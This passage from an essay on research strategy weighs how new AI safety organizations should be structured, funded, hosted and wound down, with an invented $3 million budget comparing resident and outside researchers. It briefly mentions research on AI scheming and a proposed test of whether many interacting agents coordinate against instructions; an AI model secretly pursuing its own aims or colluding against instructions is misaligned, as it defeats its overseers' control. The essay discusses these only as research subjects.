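Transformer's reporting is less systematic than the co-authorship study but more relevant to whether AI safety is a school. Many safety researchers in and around San Francisco have friends, colleagues or partners at the AI companies or in the same offices. METR has hired former employees of Coefficient Giving and other organizations close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. New donors may not change this much. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

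The AI professor David Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in ordinary venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason almost exactly describes a school, whose members talk mainly to each other. The other two are practical difficulties that a co-author could solve.

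Outsiders have noticed problems with isolation. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers, ignore the established venues and rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape language research of fifty years ago. They think a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarized in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), also found that the AI safety community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked thinking too much alike.

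Closeness among researchers also saves time. Alex Altair, who recently chose researchers for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Safety researchers post papers before review, as machine-learning researchers of every kind now do.

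These are good reasons to publish before seeking review, but not to skip outside review altogether. A tight group can share a wrong assumption for years, and publishing quickly spreads it faster. An organization could post a result at once and pay two outside critics to look for flaws in it over the next month. Their fees would be small compared with the cost of several years of work based on a mistake.

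### Independent or hosted

Founders have to decide early whether to set up a standalone institute or join a university. The Future of Humanity Institute got students and respectability from Oxford but lost control of its hiring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its freedom but stayed outside academic debate.

An organization that has to hire engineers within weeks should usually be independent of a university, because that choice is easier to correct. It can add university partners later, as the Cooperative AI Foundation did at Carnegie Mellon. Moving out of a university is harder, though FHI's governance team did it.

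If the founders choose a university, then before signing they should settle who approves new staff and who keeps the grants if the institute leaves. They should also offer to teach, as the Kennedy Institute did, so that the department has a reason to keep them.

### Residents or outside researchers

Resident researchers can work on one problem for years, and outside researchers can take the problem into departments that the organization doesn't control. A cross-cutting problem needs at least a few residents at first, because visitors like those at the Simons Institute return after a semester to more urgent work for their own employers.

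An organization that relies on residents for too long becomes the only employer in its subject, as MIRI nearly was for agent foundations. But if it relies on outsiders too early, they may take the grants and relabel their existing work, as some applicants for European complexity funding did.

The organization would be sensible to begin with residents and decide in advance when to shift funding toward outside researchers. For instance, it could promise that from its third year at least half of its research budget will go to people it doesn't employ. Without such a rule, the residents will always have a good argument for waiting another year, and they, unlike the outside researchers, will be present when the board sets the budget.

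### New venues or existing ones

Bioethics benefited from its own journal because philosophers, lawyers and doctors had nowhere else to read each other's work. Bioethicists also had universities and hospitals that wanted their work. The Foresight Institute ran its own conferences for 25 years without winning over most chemists. Starting a journal or conference seems to help when a field's audience already exists but is scattered, but it does little to create an audience.

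AI safety already has its own forum, the AI Alignment Forum, but working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member. Newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, partly by posting on LessWrong first. This keeps the quality of discussion high but excludes the people most likely to disagree.

New venues for mixed audiences can still favor one group. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed IASEAI's conference as a meeting place for safety and ethics, but felt it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

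For most new organizations, a workshop at an established conference is a better start than a journal. It costs little, and if nobody comes, the organization learns early that it hasn't attracted interest. It should consider a journal only after other venues have repeatedly rejected good papers because they fit no existing category. Papers rejected for weak methods have a different problem, which a more lenient journal would hide.

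### Whom the work serves

A new organization could work mainly for companies, governments, other researchers or the public. Companies can act on a result fastest, but they can also suppress it. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked through research for unflattering implications. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Governments have less reason to hide bad news about a company, though they may be slower to understand it.

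An organization that tests AI companies' systems could end up protecting those companies if they became its main customers, much as early ethics committees often protected hospitals. It could refuse their payment, as METR does, but it would then need other funding.

Donors may become the users everyone tries to please. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He wants more large funders, so that one grant officer's mistake can't close an organization. He advises donors for a living and acknowledges the conflict of interest. He also concedes that more funders raise the chance that one will back a harmful project all the others refused, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

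The safest user for an organization to work for is one that would act on the findings but isn't their subject. For tests of AI agents, this might be a government institute or an insurer. If the organization must work with a company, its contract should let it publish unfavourable results, except for details that would help an attacker. An organization that serves nobody in particular avoids capture but risks spending years on results that nobody needs.

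### When to hand over or close

Founders rarely plan for how an institute or program will end. Bostrom later wished he had closed FHI earlier, and MIRI dropped agent foundations before any other employer was ready to take on the researchers.

When it starts, before anyone's job depends on the outcome, an organization could set conditions for stopping or changing its plan. If most new papers on its problem come from groups it has never funded, it can hand over the remaining work. If nobody outside has used any of its results after three years, it should change the plan or close. The Simons Institute's first grant was for ten years, which is too long to wait for that review when many researchers expect the technology to change completely sooner.

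An organization that closes too early wastes the knowledge its team has built up. It could reduce that loss by keeping a year's salaries in reserve, which would give researchers time to find new posts and publish what they know, including what failed. The harm from closing too late, which keeps good people on a problem that others could handle, is harder to reduce.

### An invented budget of $3 million

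Suppose a new organization has $3 million a year to study safety failures that appear only when many AI agents interact, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the prices in this example have some basis in real grants.

The cost of a resident is the least certain figure. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch had 25 staff in the 2025 headcount. If it grows to 75, the grant comes to about $300,000 per person per year, including data and computing. But Epoch may not be tripling its staff, and it may have other income, so the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower.

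The other prices come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants: about $150,000 for a research project, up to $40,000 a year for a doctoral fellow and about $17,000 for a training place. The project grant is within the $5,000 to $200,000 that one long-running fund offers to individuals and new projects, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. The fellowship and training figures are low partly because universities or other donors probably paid the rest of the cost.

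| Yearly spending | Mostly residents | Mostly outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, $300,000 each | 8 people, $2.40 million | 2 people, $0.60 million |
| New research grants, $150,000 each | 1 grant, $0.15 million | 8 grants, $1.20 million |
| Doctoral fellows, $40,000 each | none | 10 fellows, $0.40 million |
| Training places, $17,000 each | 6 places, $0.10 million | 20 places, $0.34 million |
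| Workshops and administration | $0.35 million | $0.46 million |
| Total | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |

Over three years, the resident plan would pay for 24 person-years of research by people who work together, three outside grants and 18 training places. The outside plan would pay for only six person-years of resident research, but it would also fund 24 grants, 60 training places and ten doctoral students for all three years.

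The outside plan would do more to train researchers and increase the number of research groups. But few of the ten students would have finished their degrees by the end, and all the groups would share one funder. They would count as independent only once some of them had won funding elsewhere. Both plans could produce workshops at existing conferences, but under the outside plan the participants would be people who had to satisfy their own departments first.

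The resident plan has a better chance of attracting outside users. Eight people could build a test that runs hundreds of agents together and shows whether they start to coordinate against instructions. A government institute could then use the test without adopting the team's theories. Twenty-four separate grants are more likely to produce 24 interesting papers, with nobody responsible for combining them.

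Under the resident plan, the eight colleagues would quickly agree on the main problems, but that would be little evidence of a field if no one else agreed. Grantees under the outside plan could disagree about the problem without losing their jobs, so if they still converged on a few questions after three years, that would be stronger evidence.

For this problem, the resident plan looks better for the first two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners already offer outside grants, so a small organization would add little by offering more. Few people seem to work on the subject full time. The 2025 headcount listed two organizations under multi-agent alignment, with a total of 11 staff, though it surely missed others. The outside plan would be better in a subject with plenty of full-time researchers and no money for students.

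The choice also depends on whether companies would let the team run large groups of their newest agents. If they refused, the test would be far less useful, and they would refuse university grantees too. The founders should therefore ask for access before they hire all eight people. If they don't get it, they could start with one or two residents and models that anyone can download.

### The case against founding anything

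A neglected problem doesn't necessarily need a new organization. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, may be right that there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns", but every organization needs a director and people to raise money and run the office, and AI safety is shortest of these people. Gertler cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 people for other kinds of work. A founder who hires a good manager has therefore probably taken one from another safety group.

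An existing laboratory could often start sooner than a new institute. A university group already has students and a payroll office. A team inside an AI company can study unreleased models, ask the engineers why the models behave as they do, and perhaps fix faults before release. The main objection to a company team is that its employer can overrule it or keep its findings private. This matters a great deal when the team is investigating the company's own accident, but less when it is working on a technical problem that the company also wants to solve.

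Grants to existing laboratories could achieve more in some cases, as they did in molecular biology, but good grantmakers are scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient Giving's staff, says that they had to close a call for proposals because they lacked people to run it. A funder short of staff has a reason to prefer a few large grants, since one grant of $20 million takes much less work than a hundred of $200,000. This may partly explain its enthusiasm for big new organizations. A donor with $3 million and good judgement might do more by finding the small projects that such a funder has no time to assess.

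A standards body may be the right place to work on problems that need every company to do the same thing. For example, investigators can trace harmful agents to their owners only if all agents carry compatible identification, and another research institute can't bring that about. But a standards body needs to know what to require. Nobody yet knows how to test hundreds of agents together reliably, so a testing standard written now might be as easy to meet as the accreditation rule on hospital ethics.

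One argument for founding a new organization is that existing ones have had years to take up these problems and haven't. Their managers have other priorities, and someone who works on a problem in their spare time will drop it when a deadline comes. Faster funding has also made founding easier than it used to be. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. That left little time to find out whether an existing mathematics institute would have taken the money and done the same work.

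Before registering a new organization, founders could offer the whole budget, with a written description of the problem, to the two or three existing groups best placed to work on it. If a group accepts and assigns full-time staff, the founders would save a year of hiring and paperwork. If all of them refuse, the founders will have much better evidence that nobody has taken responsibility for the problem, and they would learn from the reasons for the refusals what the new organization has to do differently.
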